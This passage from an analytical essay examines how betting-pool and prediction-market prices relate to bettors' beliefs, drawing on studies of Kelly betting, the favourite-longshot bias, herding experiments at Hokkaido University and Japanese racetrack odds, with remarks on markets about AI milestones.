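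For the proof, Eisenberg and Gale took the logarithm of the fraction of the pool that each bettor expects to collect, multiplied it by that bettor's budget, and added up the results. The bets that maximize this sum also put the betting in balance.

In practice people bet one after another. Brown and Lin model this in *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*. Each new bettor has a belief drawn at random from a fixed population and stakes one dollar on the horse that offers the best value at the current odds. They show that, as the number of bets grows, the win shares are still certain to converge to the balanced ones.

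Even without herders, the balanced shares generally differ from m, the limit in the herding formula described earlier. In one of Brown and Lin's four-horse examples, the average beliefs are 12%, 12%, 38% and 38%, while the balanced win shares are 15%, 15%, 35% and 35%. Favourites usually get a smaller share of the money than their average belief in such examples, but in a two-horse race with an unusual spread of beliefs, the favourite's average belief is 52% and its share is 53%.

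### Why a price need not be the average belief

With two outcomes, the betting is in balance when the price of Yes equals the fraction of the money held by people who think Yes is worth more than its price. Freeman and Pennock, in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, give an example with four bettors who put the chance of Yes at 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and have 1, 1, 3 and 6 units to bet, respectively. The price is 60%, while the average belief weighted by money is 67%. If the richest bettor became 99% sure instead of 80%, the price would still be 60%, because that bettor was already staking everything on Yes.

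In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), the economist Charles Manski used this property to criticise reading prices as probabilities. He assumed that traders maximise their expected winnings, stake their whole budgets, and have the same average budget whether they favour Yes or No. A contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power by June 2003 once cost 75 cents. At that price, a dollar buys 1.33 Yes shares or 4 No shares. The numbers of Yes and No shares must match, so three times as much money must be on Yes. Under his assumptions, this means 75% of the traders thought the chance was above 75%, but the price doesn't show how far above.

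The average belief could have been as low as 56%, if the optimists were barely above 75% and everyone else was at 0%. It could have been as high as 94%, if the optimists were certain and everyone else was just below 75%. In general, a price of π is consistent with any average belief between π² and 2π − π². For the 23% price on the FrontierMath question, the range would be 5% to 41%.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) replied that advocates of prediction markets never needed the price to equal the average belief, only to predict the event well. That is a fair answer for someone who only wants a forecast, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what the experts think.

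Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, question the assumption that traders stake everything on any small advantage. Cautious traders bet more when they disagree more with the price, so the price depends on the strength of their beliefs. If traders value money logarithmically, so that each doubling of wealth is equally welcome, they bet in proportion to their disagreement. The price then equals the average belief, or the average weighted by wealth if richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones.

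Other attitudes to risk make some difference. When beliefs are spread evenly over 10 percentage points, Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that the price is typically within a percentage point of the average belief. Traders who take more risk than logarithmic traders push the price towards 50%, and more cautious ones push it towards 0 or 100%. The gap between price and average belief grows when beliefs are more dispersed, and is largest for prices near 0 or 100%. Manski's traders consistently produce the largest gaps.

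Their field evidence also favours the milder view. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and about 62% of people polled thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. The average belief that fits both figures is between 54% and 59%, depending on the assumed attitude to risk and spread of opinion. But an election that close is an easy test, since most models give similar results near 50%. In a contest with about 1,300 forecasts per American football game, market prices were close to the average forecast but slightly more extreme, as expected if traders are very cautious.

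The gap between traders' average belief and the price is probably much smaller than the maximum Manski's bounds allow, at least for prices between about 20 and 80 cents. This is less certain for a 5-cent contract on a distant AI milestone, because the price is near zero and traders may disagree enormously.

### Traders who give weight to the price

Traders with logarithmic preferences follow the Kelly rule, a betting strategy that maximises the long-run growth of wealth. At a price of π, someone who believes p stakes a fraction (p − π)/(1 − π) of their wealth on Yes. With a belief of 80% and a price of 60%, the stake is half. Many gamblers consider this too risky and bet only a fixed fraction λ of the Kelly amount, which is called fractional Kelly betting. (This λ is unrelated to those in the herding models.)

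Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that a gambler who stakes a fraction λ of the full Kelly bet behaves exactly like a full Kelly bettor who has moved part of the way from their own probability, p, towards the market price, π. The revised belief is λp + (1 − λ)π.

The market price follows in a few steps. A full Kelly bettor with wealth w buys w(p − π)/[π(1 − π)] Yes shares, where a negative number means No shares. Replacing p with the revised belief turns p − π into λ(p − π). Every Yes share needs a matching No share, so the purchases must add up to zero across all traders. The factor π(1 − π) is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves

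Σ λw(p − π) = 0, and therefore π = Σ λwp / Σ λw.

The price is thus an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by each trader's wealth times self-confidence. Suppose experts hold 10% of the money and put the probability at 90%, while everyone else puts it at 50%. The experts have full self-confidence (λ = 1), and the others' self-confidence varies across the table.

| Weight the others put on their own view | Price | Experts' weight in the average |
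|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 53% |
| 0.01 | 87% | 92% |

If the others give their own view a weight of 0.1, for instance, the price is (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.5)/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 71%. The experts have no more money than before, but the others bet against them much less. About a third fewer shares change hands, so a price can reflect more of the experts' information with less trading. If the experts also gave their own view a weight of 0.1, the price would return to 54%, because confidence affects the price only when it differs between the groups.

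The formula does not account for whether the confident 10% are right, so the price would be 71% either way. If a false rumour had misled them and the true probability were 50%, the others' deference would increase the error from 4 percentage points to 21.

A fractional Kelly trader who puts no weight on their own view has no reason to trade at any price, whereas a herder adds a bet to the pool. The Kelly trader therefore leaves the price to be set by traders who put some weight on their own views.

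The effect also depends on traders betting cautiously. Manski shows that if traders stake everything, moving their beliefs partway towards the price changes nothing, because nobody's belief crosses the price. In the example with the experts, the price would then be 50% however much the others deferred. The experts would put their 10% of the money on Yes, and the others, who see no advantage either way at that price, would split theirs between Yes and No to balance it.

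Beygelzimer and colleagues give a Bayesian rule, under simple assumptions, for the weight λ a trader should put on their own belief rather than the market price. If the trader's belief rests on t observations and the market's on t′, λ should be t/(t + t′). A trader with 10 observations who credits the market with 90 should use 0.1. But if most of the market's apparent evidence is copied and only 10 of its observations are independent, λ should be 0.5.

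Traders who are confident but wrong lose money, which reduces their influence on later questions. A full Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by p/π when a question resolves Yes and by (1 − p)/(1 − π) when it resolves No. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this moves money between traders just as Bayes' theorem would move probability between rival theories. If everyone in the example trusts themselves fully, the experts' share of the money rises from 10% to 17% after a Yes and falls to 2% after a No. If the others use a weight of 0.1, the experts' share rises only to 13% after a Yes and falls only to 3% after a No.

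Deference therefore gives a confident minority more influence and makes that influence fade more slowly. Over a long series of questions, a market of full Kelly bettors forecasts almost as well as its best trader. When all the traders in a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues used a weight of 0.2, the price kept swinging with the most recent outcomes. When AI milestones take years to resolve, there are few chances for money to move to the more accurate traders.

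### The favourite-longshot bias

The favourite-longshot bias is Griffith's finding that favourites win more often than their odds imply and outsiders less often. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen argue that it arises because bettors can't respond to information that only the final odds reveal. Many people at a racetrack bet in the last seconds, effectively at the same time, so they don't see each other's bets first.

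Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, start with two horses that are equally likely to win. Each bettor receives a private tip that is right two times in three, and bets on it. For an observer who sees the final bets, a bet on one horse cancels out a bet on the other, and each bet by which the favourite leads doubles the odds that it will win.

| Final bets | Favourite's win share | Its actual chance of winning |
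|---|---|---|
| 2 to 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 80% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | over 99.999% |

With two bettors, the favourite's share of the pool exaggerates its chance, the reverse of the usual bias, but with four the share understates it. With 100 bettors, a lead of 20 bets is overwhelming evidence for the favourite, yet it has only 60% of the pool. If the bettors could see these final figures and bet again, they would all switch to the favourite until its payout was no longer attractive.

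The direction of the bias depends on how much information the bets contain relative to noise. If each tip were right only 50.2% of the time, a 60 to 40 split would put the favourite's chance at 54%, so its 60% share of the bets would again overstate its chance. Lotteries are the extreme case, since nobody has information about the winning number. A popular number is no more likely to come up than any other but pays less, because more people share the prize.

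Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010) also predict that the usual bias should be stronger when there are more informed bettors or better tips, and weaker when bettors are spread over many possible outcomes. It should also be stronger when the operator takes a larger cut, because people with weak opinions stop betting and the remaining bets are more informative. If all the tips share a source of error, even a huge lead can't make the favourite certain. For example, if every tip comes from the same leaked test result, and the leak points to the right outcome 80% of the time, the favourite's chance can't exceed 80%, however many people bet on it.

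Copied bets also weaken the evidence, and bettors who follow the crowd and always back the leader inflate its win share. These two effects can offset the usual bias, so odds that look well calibrated may contain errors that cancel out.

Another explanation is that bettors enjoy risk and will accept a worse average return for a small chance of a large win. Bets on outsiders must then have a worse average return, or all these bettors would prefer them. Whelan considers this explanation elegant but doubts it, since the same people buy insurance and don't regularly bet on coin tosses with friends. It is also hard to believe that bettors knowingly accept the very heavy average losses on extreme outsiders.

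People may instead overestimate small chances, as Griffith suggested. This explanation doesn't require bettors to like risk, but Ottaviani and Sørensen note that it must assume further mistakes to also fit the prices of more complicated bets, such as naming the first two horses in order. Neither a love of risk nor a misjudgement of small chances naturally explains why the bias should reverse when there are few bettors for each outcome.

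Whelan prefers an explanation based on disagreement alone, which extends Ali's argument from 1977. Suppose an outsider in a two-horse race has a 10% chance of winning, and bettors' estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 20%. If the outsider's share of the money were 10%, half the crowd would think it good value and back it. Without an operator's cut, the betting balances only when the outsider has 16.7% of the money, because one-sixth of the crowd puts its chance above 16.7%. The favourite gets the other 83.3%, although its true chance is 90%. If the estimates ranged only from 5% to 15%, the outsider's share would be 13.6%.

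These explanations are compatible, but they don't apply equally to AI markets. On an order book, traders can respond to what they learn from the price until the market closes, which removes much of the effect that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe. Disagreement also causes less bias if traders bet cautiously. For example, full Kelly bettors with the same estimates as Whelan's crowd would price the outsider at exactly 10%. Bettors' taste for long shots and their tendency to overestimate small chances could affect either kind of market.

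### Contracts that pay years later

Betting on distant milestones ties up money until the question resolves, which adds a source of error that horse-race betting lacks. If a trader can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a certain payout of $1 in three years is worth $1/1.05³, or about 86 cents, today. A contract could therefore trade at 86 cents even if everyone were certain it would pay out.

The delay discourages buyers on both sides. Suppose Yes costs 70 cents and No 30 cents, and the contract pays in three years without interest. Buying Yes is worthwhile only for someone who puts the chance above 81%, and buying No only for someone who puts it below 65%. Anyone in between does better to keep their money elsewhere, even if they are well informed and think the price is wrong by several points. Two traders therefore have to disagree by about 16 points before they would both want to bet, on opposite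 sides. If the contract pays in one year, they have to disagree by 5 points.

Low prices are especially hard to correct. If Yes costs 10 cents on something that certainly won't happen within three years, a sceptic can buy No for 90 cents and collect a dollar at the end. That return is only 3.6% a year, so an informed sceptic may leave the price alone. Even if Yes cost 13 cents, buying No on an impossible event would not be worth the wait. The resulting overpricing resembles the favourite-longshot bias to someone who looks only at prices, although nobody has misjudged the chances or enjoyed the risk.

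The wait for payment is a bigger problem with milestone questions, because Yes can pay as soon as the milestone is reached, while No usually pays only after the deadline. A trader who needs the money sooner can sell early, but the buyer will want a discount for waiting the remaining time.

Interest on open positions reduces the discount on distant payouts. If traders could earn 5% elsewhere, a guaranteed dollar in three years is worth about 86 cents today without interest, but about 97 cents if the platform pays 4%. Kalshi has paid returns on open positions, and Polymarket has done so in selected long-dated markets, but these terms can change before a contract settles. Metaculus forecasters tie up no money, so their forecast for a distant milestone can differ from a market price by several percentage points even if forecasters and traders believe the same thing.

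## Laboratory tests of herding under pari-mutuel payoffs

In theory, a betting pool can settle on the wrong side if herders all bet on the favorite, but not if they copy the odds proportionally. *Collective Adoption of Max-Min Strategy in an Information Cascade Voting Experiment* (Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi, 2012) tested how people herd by paying students at Hokkaido University in two ways for answering the same quiz. When a right answer earned a fixed reward, students who didn't know the answer followed the majority strongly. When more popular answers earned a smaller reward, these students copied roughly in proportion to the odds.

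### The Hokkaido quiz

Mori and colleagues ran one experiment with 120 students and an earlier one with 104. In each, they divided the students into two groups, and the members of each group took turns answering each of 120 two-choice questions. Every question produced two sequences of about 50 to 60 answers, for a total of 240 sequences per experiment.

The questions had to be hard enough that many students would guess. For a pilot version, Mori and colleagues picked questions that only one of the five experimenters could answer. One question in the final quiz was whether a rhinoceros or a giraffe has a horn at birth (the giraffe does). On a sample screen, 22 of 31 students had named Beethoven as the composer of the "Pathétique" symphony, which Tchaikovsky wrote.

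Students first answered each question alone, then again after seeing how many earlier students had chosen each option. A right answer earned two points both times. Finally, they answered after seeing a multiplier for each option instead of the counts, and a right answer earned the multiplier for that option in points. The multiplier was the total number of earlier answers plus one, divided by the number for that option plus one. If one student had chosen A and eight had chosen B, the multipliers were 10/2 = 5 for A and 10/9, or about 1.1, for B.

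These are essentially pari-mutuel odds without an operator's cut, except that students earned the multiplier shown on their screen when they answered, so later answers couldn't reduce it. The stakes were tiny. Students earned one yen, or about one US cent, per point, plus 500 yen for taking part.

### Estimating how many students were guessing

To study the herders, Mori and colleagues first estimated how many there were. They assumed that, on any question, a student either knew the answer and was always right, or knew nothing and guessed correctly half the time. If h is the share who knew nothing, the expected share of right answers when students answer alone is 1 − h/2, so they estimated h as twice the share of wrong answers. For example, if 70% of students were right on their own, the estimate would be 60% herders and 40% informed.

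The two groups found mostly the same questions hard. Their scores on each question had a correlation of 0.90 in the larger experiment and 0.82 in the smaller one, so the estimate depends largely on the question.

The method fails when a question misleads most people. If only 30% of students are right on their own, the formula gives an impossible herding share of 140%. Mori and colleagues discarded sequences in which fewer than 45% of students were right alone, or in which the share of right answers later fell below the estimated informed share. This left 167 of the 240 sequences in the larger experiment and 177 in the other. The results therefore don't cover questions on which most people start with the same mistaken belief, where copying might do the most harm.

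### How the guessers copied

Mori and colleagues subtracted the informed students' answers to calculate how a herder's choice depended on an option's popularity. In the larger experiment, when rewards were fixed, each percentage point of popularity above 50% raised a herder's chance of choosing the option by about two points, so an option with 60% of the earlier answers attracted about 70% of herders. Students in the other experiment copied more cautiously, perhaps because they had first seen the answers of just one, five, 11 and 21 predecessors.

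With multipliers, the share of herders who chose an option roughly matched its share of the answers, so an option with 60% of the answers attracted about 60% of herders. This held for shares between 25% and 75%, which correspond to multipliers between 4 and 4/3. Beyond that range, some herders preferred the long shot, and only about three-quarters of herders backed the leading option however popular it became.

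This preference for long shots made the crowd somewhat less accurate. With fixed rewards, up to about 90% of herders backed a strong leader. If 40% of the crowd are herders and the informed students all answer correctly, the share of correct answers settles near 96% with fixed rewards and near 90% with multipliers. The experimental crowds behaved much like this on the easier questions. Herders were correct more often with fixed rewards than with multipliers at every level of difficulty except the hardest.

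But a crowd can choose the right answer more often and still give worse probabilities. Suppose informed people favour A by 70 to 30 and half the crowd herds. A's share ends up at about 80% if the herders copy as the students did with fixed rewards, and at 70%, the average informed belief, if they copy as the students did with multipliers. These shares are calculated from the measured behaviour, since all informed students agreed under the quiz's assumptions.

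### Why proportional copying is the safe choice

The earlier racetrack example showed that a bettor who splits a stake in proportion to the win shares gets the same amount back whichever horse wins. Mori and colleagues derive this rule for someone who can't put any probability on the answer. Suppose such a person puts a fraction x of one unit on A and the rest on B. The return is M<sub>A</sub>x if A is right and M<sub>B</sub>(1 − x) if B is right, where M<sub>A</sub> and M<sub>B</sub> are the multipliers. Raising x increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is as large as possible when they are equal. This gives

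x = M<sub>B</sub> / (M<sub>A</sub> + M<sub>B</sub>),

which in a large crowd is simply A's share of the earlier answers.

If 75% of earlier answers are for A, the multipliers are about 4/3 for A and 4 for the other answer. Splitting the unit 75 to 25 returns one unit whichever answer is right, while putting it all on A returns 1.33 or nothing. The split is a max-min strategy, which means it makes the worst outcome as good as possible.

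The proportional split is cautious but doesn't necessarily earn the most. A herder who thinks the odds are accurate expects one unit back from any split, so splitting proportionally only reduces risk. A herder who knows that some of the crowd are informed can probably do better by backing the leader. On questions with about 60% herders, the final majority was right in all 71 sequences with multipliers. A student who backed a 75% majority late in one of these sequences could have earned 1.33 points almost every time.

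The students also had to choose one option, so the proportional pattern describes only their average behaviour. Each student may have chosen roughly at random in proportion to the odds, or some may have always backed leaders while others always backed long shots. Mori and colleagues suggest letting people divide their votes to find out which.

### When the crowd gets stuck

The table combines the two experiments and shows how often the majority was wrong at the end.

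| Estimated herding share (average) | Sequences | Majority wrong, fixed reward | Majority wrong, multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 97% | 81 | 34 | 32 |
| About 79% | 97 | 15 | 8 |
| About 62% | 71 | 2 | 0 |
| About 41% or lower | 95 | 0 | 0 |

Multipliers helped most when herders made up about four-fifths of the crowd. When nearly everyone was guessing, the majority was wrong about 40% of the time under either rule.

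A majority that is wrong after 50 or 60 answers might still recover in a longer sequence. Mori and colleagues therefore put the measured copying rates into the herding model and calculated the share of herders above which the majority can settle on the wrong answer. With fixed rewards, this threshold was 86.0% in the larger experiment and 86.5% in the other. With multipliers, it was 95.7% and 96.7%. The threshold would be 50% if herders always backed the leader, so even the students with fixed rewards copied less rigidly than that.

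The threshold for multipliers is especially uncertain. Proportional copying creates no wrong resting point, so the estimate of about 96% depends on small departures from proportional copying near an even split. Measurement errors are large there, and Mori and colleagues conclude only that the threshold is higher with multipliers than with fixed rewards. The order may also explain part of the difference, because students always saw the multipliers last, after answering the same question with the counts in view.

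Both thresholds also assume that informed people are unanimous and right, and disagreement among them lowers the threshold here too. To roughly approximate the behaviour seen under fixed rewards, suppose the share of herders backing the leader rises two percentage points for each point the leader gains, up to 90%. The threshold is then 78% if informed people are unanimous, but 67% if they split 70 to 30.

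Limiting what people see of others' answers reduces the risk that most of them answer wrongly. In the experiment with 104 students, fewer than a quarter of the answers were right in 8 of the 240 sequences when students answered alone, 12 when they saw the last five answers, and 42 when they saw the full count. But over 85% of the answers were right in 104 sequences when students saw the full count, compared with 38 when they saw the last five answers and 13 when they answered alone.

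Hino, Irie and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment*, asked students which of two urns the experimenters had chosen. They gave each student a private clue, the colour of one ball from that urn, so they didn't have to guess who was informed. The clues were right five, six, seven or eight times in nine, depending on the question. Students also saw the earlier choices, and the reward for a right answer didn't depend on how many others chose it.

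Hino and colleagues measured how much the first student's choice affected later ones and extrapolated the effect to very long sequences. The effect persisted when the clues were right five or six times in nine, but disappeared when they were right seven or eight times. In a simple textbook model, the effect never disappears, because everyone copies as soon as one option is two choices ahead. With clues that are right six times in nine, that model gives a 20% chance that the crowd settles permanently on the wrong option. The students sometimes trusted their own clue over the majority, which probably helped later students recover from a bad start.

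### Betting pools with private clues

Quiz answers are a crude substitute for bets, since the students had no deadline to exploit and later answers couldn't change their payout. In *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets*, Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer (2007) ran small pools that paid at the final odds. In each of 20 rounds, eight people took turns, in random order, betting one unit on one of two equally likely colours. Each person could see the current odds and had a private clue that was right 75% of the time.

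As with the earlier racetrack tips, win shares in such a pool can understate the evidence even if everyone follows their own clue. Koessler and colleagues therefore compared the final odds with those of an imaginary pool in which each bettor also knew all the earlier clues. To estimate how much of the available information reached the odds, they measured how far the real odds had moved from even towards that benchmark. The odds moved about 50% of the way in ordinary betting, 53% when other people watched and stated their own probabilities, and 68% when the bettors themselves had to state probabilities.

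By the end of every round, the clues together gave one colour at least a 90% chance. But in ordinary betting, the favourite's final win share was 75% or lower in 87.5% of the pools. When bettors stated probabilities, this was true of about 44% of the pools.

The bettors' mistakes show that they copied earlier bets too rarely when copying was sensible. Koessler and colleagues calculated what a bettor should do after drawing the right conclusions from earlier bets, assuming the current odds were final.

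| Mistake, as a share of the occasions on which it was possible | Ordinary betting | Bettors also state probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Following one's own clue when one should join the favourite | 59% | 39% |
| Joining the favourite when one should follow one's own clue | 22% | 34% |
| Betting against both the favourite and one's own clue | 11% | 3% |

Stating a probability seems to have made people think about how likely an outcome was as well as how much it paid, but it didn't stop them from betting on the favourite when they shouldn't have. Betting also improved forecasting. Forecasts from people who only watched were off by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 9 for those who also bet, although both groups earned money for accurate forecasts.

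Plott, Wit and Yang (2003), in *Parimutuel betting markets as information aggregation devices*, found that the odds depended on how hard the clues were to combine. In a simple setting, the odds were closest to the predictions of a model in which bettors learn from the market. In a more complex setting, models in which bettors use only their own clues fitted better, though the odds still combined some of the information.

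The original data were lost, so Kálovcová and Ortmann (2009) repeated the complex setting with 109 students in *Understanding the Plott-Wit-Yang Paradox*. Each round had six equally likely outcomes. The experimenters filled an urn with five balls for the winning outcome and two for each of the others, and each student saw three random draws. Three matching draws raised an outcome's probability from 17% to about 76%, and two raised it to 49%.

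The final odds were still far from what all the draws together implied. On average, about half the money would have had to move to another outcome for the odds to match the combined evidence. If every student had bet on the outcome their own draws favoured, the figure would have been almost the same, at 51.5%. Favourites had an average win share of 52% but won 66% of the 144 rounds, although Kálovcová and Ortmann did not find this difference statistically significant.

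The students were nevertheless watching the odds closely. They put about a third of their money on outcomes they would have ignored if they had used only their own draws. Their bets matched the current odds more closely than they matched their private evidence, increasingly so in later rounds.

Kálovcová and Ortmann explain why copying is hard to detect from the final odds. Suppose one bettor has a clue for A and another has an equally good clue for B. If each follows only their own clue, the money is evenly divided between A and B. If they learn from each other and both split their bets equally, the money is divided the same way, so the copying can show up in individual betting records but not in the final odds.

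### Late and simultaneous bets

An informed bettor in a pool has good reason to wait. Ottaviani and Sørensen explain in *Late Informed Betting and the Favorite-Longshot Bias* that betting at the last minute keeps private information from rivals who could use it and reduce the bettor's payout. Plott, Wit and Yang observed waiting and bluffing in their experiment, and found that both kept information out of the odds.

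Waiting also suits people who only want to copy other bettors. In pilot sessions, Kálovcová and Ortmann saw students wait until just before betting closed and then put everything on the favourite. This was profitable in the long run because the favourite was usually right, but it meant the odds did not reflect those students' own clues. In the main experiment, they closed the betting at a random moment and paid for only four of the 16 rounds, which made this strategy riskier.

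Late betting does less harm when late bettors use their own information. *Parimutuel Betting under Asymmetric Information* (Koessler and Ziegelmeyer, 2002) shows that if everyone bets at once, there is always an equilibrium in which all bettors use their private information, and with enough bettors it is the only one. When people bet in sequence, an equilibrium that reveals all their information may not exist, and it disappears as the number of bettors grows. A last-minute rush can therefore add many independent judgements to the pool, or many bets that copy the odds shown a minute earlier.

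In *Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, Axelrod, Kulick and colleagues (2007) tried to discourage waiting by raising the ticket price from 90 to 210 units over two minutes of betting. They used the same six outcomes and clues. In ordinary rounds, the market favourite won about 71% of the time, while the favourite according to all the clues combined won about 98%. The market predicted the winner better than 96% of participants could have from their own clues.

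In some rounds, Axelrod and colleagues published the closing odds without revealing the winner, then ran a second, separate pool on the same outcome. When people bet on an outcome for the first time, the favourite drew an average of 63% of the money and won 68% of the time, while the three least popular options together drew 10% of the money and won 3% of the time. In the second pools, the favourite drew 73% of the money and won 71% of the time. Axelrod and colleagues conclude that the favourite-longshot bias came from betting that had not yet settled, not from the bettors' psychology.

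That conclusion is probably too strong. The second pools numbered only 42. The three least popular outcomes together still had about 6% of the money and never won, but if their combined chance were really 6%, they would still win none of the 42 pools about 7% of the time. The Hokkaido students also favoured long shots when they knew exactly what each answer would pay, so unsettled odds can't explain their choices.

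### Which AI venues make copying costly

None of these experiments concerned AI milestones, so applying their results to AI venues is an inference from the payoff rules. The table shows what each type of venue offers someone who copies the crowd by backing a 70% favourite.

| Venue | Return per unit staked if the favourite wins | When the bettor knows the return |
|---|---|---|
| Pool with a 20% cut | 1.14, or less if others follow | At the close |
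| Order book, buying at 70 cents | 1.43 before fees | At purchase |
| Automated market maker showing 70% | Below 1.43, and lower for larger bets | At purchase |
| Forecast without stakes | No stake; a score for accuracy | After the outcome |

Copying other bettors reduces returns most directly in a pari-mutuel pool, because followers' bets lower the payout on the outcome they back. Even a copier who divides a stake across the outcomes in the same proportions as the pool loses the percentage that the operator takes.

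On Polymarket and Kalshi, the return on a popular outcome is also lower, but later trades can't reduce it, so these markets are closer to the Hokkaido multipliers than a racetrack is. On Manifold, the copier's own bet also raises the price they pay. In the earlier example of a small market at 50%, a 50-unit bet on Yes bought 83.3 shares at an average price of 0.60. If people respond to these prices as the students did to multipliers, proportional copying should be more common than majority copying, and very strong favourites may be underpriced.

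Koessler and colleagues describe an internet experiment by Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider in which the price adjusted automatically for earlier bets, so participants always did best by following their own clue. Only 50% to 66% did so, and many bet against both their clue and the favourite.

Traders on an order book can also sell before the question resolves, which nobody in the Hokkaido quiz or the laboratory pools could do. Someone who buys Yes at 60 cents and sells to later followers at 70 makes 10 cents a share, whether or not the milestone happens. This gives traders a reason to join a rising market early and could bring back majority copying that the payout alone would discourage.

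Copying carries the least risk on Metaculus, where forecasters stake no money. But a fixed reward doesn't have the same effect there as in the quiz. Students in the quiz had to choose one option, and about 90% of herders who saw 70% support for an option chose it, whereas a Metaculus forecaster who sees 70% can enter 70%. A hundred such copies leave the median unchanged, but they make it slower to move and make the forecast seem to rest on more independent opinions than it does.

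A poll can forecast better than a market even when participants can easily copy one another. In laboratory tests by Healy, Linardi and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Markets*, a repeated poll outperformed an order-book market when traders were few and the information was complex. Many small AI markets fit that description.

The payoff rule probably also affects how many people copy. The Hokkaido students had to answer every question. In a betting market, someone who knows nothing about an AI milestone can stay out and avoid the fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. Copying on a free platform takes only a little time, so the herding share may well be higher there, even though each copy distorts the number less.

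## What racetrack records show about herding and convergence

Racetrack bettors stake their own money and can decline to bet, so they may copy more or less than the students in the experiments did. The most detailed evidence on how much they copy comes from the Japan Racing Association (JRA), which runs Japan's main races. In 2008 it announced the odds about 80 times per race while the pool filled, and the records show how each horse's win share moved towards its final value. Two studies fitted the herding formula to these records and got very different estimates of the share of informed bettors. Mori and Hisakado (2010) put it at about one quarter, while Sugawara and Mori (2025) found that it rose from one third early in the betting to practically 100% by the time half the money was in.

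### Two estimates of the informed share

Mori and Hisakado studied 2,471 races that each drew between 100,000 and 300,000 votes, where a vote is one unit bet on a horse to win. At each stage of the betting, they calculated the mean squared difference between the horses' current and final shares of the votes. This fell in proportion to the number of votes raised to the power −0.488. When the number of votes grew tenfold, the mean squared difference fell to about a third, whereas with independent bets it would have fallen to a tenth.

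Under the herding formula, the squared error falls as n<sup>−2r</sup> when r, the share of informed bettors, is below one half. Setting 2r equal to 0.488 gives an r of 0.244, or about one informed bettor for every three herders. This estimate uses only about the first 30,000 votes, because after that the shares approached their final values faster than the power law predicts.

Sugawara and Mori estimated r separately for each stage of the betting in 3,450 races with 50,180 horses. They measured time by n, the percentage of the final pool already bet. Under the herding formula, the next 1% of the pool should close a fraction r/(n + 1) of the gap between a horse's share and the value it is heading for. Suppose a horse has 10% of the pool when n is 9 and will finish with 14%. If its share rises by 0.2 points over the next 1% of the pool, it closes one-twentieth of the four-point gap. Multiplying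 by n + 1, which is 10, gives an r of 0.5.

A regression over all the horses does this calculation on average. The estimates rose along a roughly straight line from 0.334 at n = 1, some eight hours before the start, to 0.992 at n = 50. Sugawara and Mori stopped there because later shares are too close to the final ones to give a reliable slope. Among horses that finished with at least 40% of the pool, r stayed near 0.4 until 30% of the money was in, then climbed to 1. These strong favourites were 1.6% of all the horses, so the estimate for them is rough. Sugawara and Mori suggest that bettors imitate less as the race approaches because they become more confident in their own judgement.

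### Why the estimate would rise anyway

Both studies measure how far a horse's share is from its final share, which they use in place of its true chance of winning. But every horse reaches its final share when betting closes, regardless of who bet or what they knew. Any gap remaining near the close has to disappear within a few more votes, so the regression is bound to give a large r there.

Neither study calculates the size of this effect, but it follows from the herding formula. Suppose r is constant and chance plays no part. The gap between a horse's share and the average informed belief then shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)<sup>−r</sup>, and some of it is still there when betting closes at n = N. The movement of the odds depends on this full gap, but the regression divides the movement by the smaller gap to the final share. Instead of r, it therefore returns

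r / (1 − ((n + 1)/(N + 1))<sup>r</sup>).

The table applies this to r = 0.244 and N = 100.

| Percentage of the pool already bet (n) | Sugawara and Mori's fitted line | Result if r is always 0.244 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.59 |

In the last column, the informed share stays the same, but the estimate quadruples and ends too high to be a fraction of bettors. A rising estimate alone therefore doesn't show that herders were leaving. The same regression on a closed market about an AI milestone would also produce an r that rises towards the end.

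The estimate of 0.992 for r at the halfway mark can also be read more simply, as showing little more than that the odds kept drifting steadily until the close. If a share covers its remaining distance at a steady pace over the last 50 steps, each step closes one-fiftieth of that distance, and multiplying by 51 gives 1.02, which is close to the estimate.

A constant r doesn't fit the records either. Even an r close to zero would give a value of about 1.5 at the halfway mark, well above the measured one. The odds evidently had further to move in the second half of the betting than a constant r allows, which suggests that late bets were different. We can't tell from the regression whether herders had begun to think for themselves or a different group of people had arrived.

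The 2010 estimate has the same weakness. If r had been 0.244 throughout, and chance had played no part, the squared distance to the final share would have fallen with an exponent of about 0.77 between the first announcement and 30,000 votes, rather than 0.488. Either r was lower than 0.244 in the early betting, or late bettors corrected more of the error than the formula accounts for.

Mori and Hisakado doubted that a late influx of informed bettors explained why the shares converged faster after 30,000 votes. They also used the actual winners to track how well the odds ranked the horses. A larger proportion of informed bettors should have made the ranking improve faster too, but it kept improving at the same slow rate. This is evidence against the explanation that Sugawara and Mori later gave, although the 2010 study also can't show what else had changed.

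### Slow odds without any copying

The odds can also drift when nobody copies. Suppose all bettors are independent. Those who bet in the first half of the pool put 20% of their money on a horse, and those who bet in the second half like it better and put 30% on it, so its final share is 25%. During the first half, the share stays at 20%, five points short of its final value, and the regression gives an r of zero, as it would if every bettor were a herder. When the second group arrives, the estimate jumps to 2.

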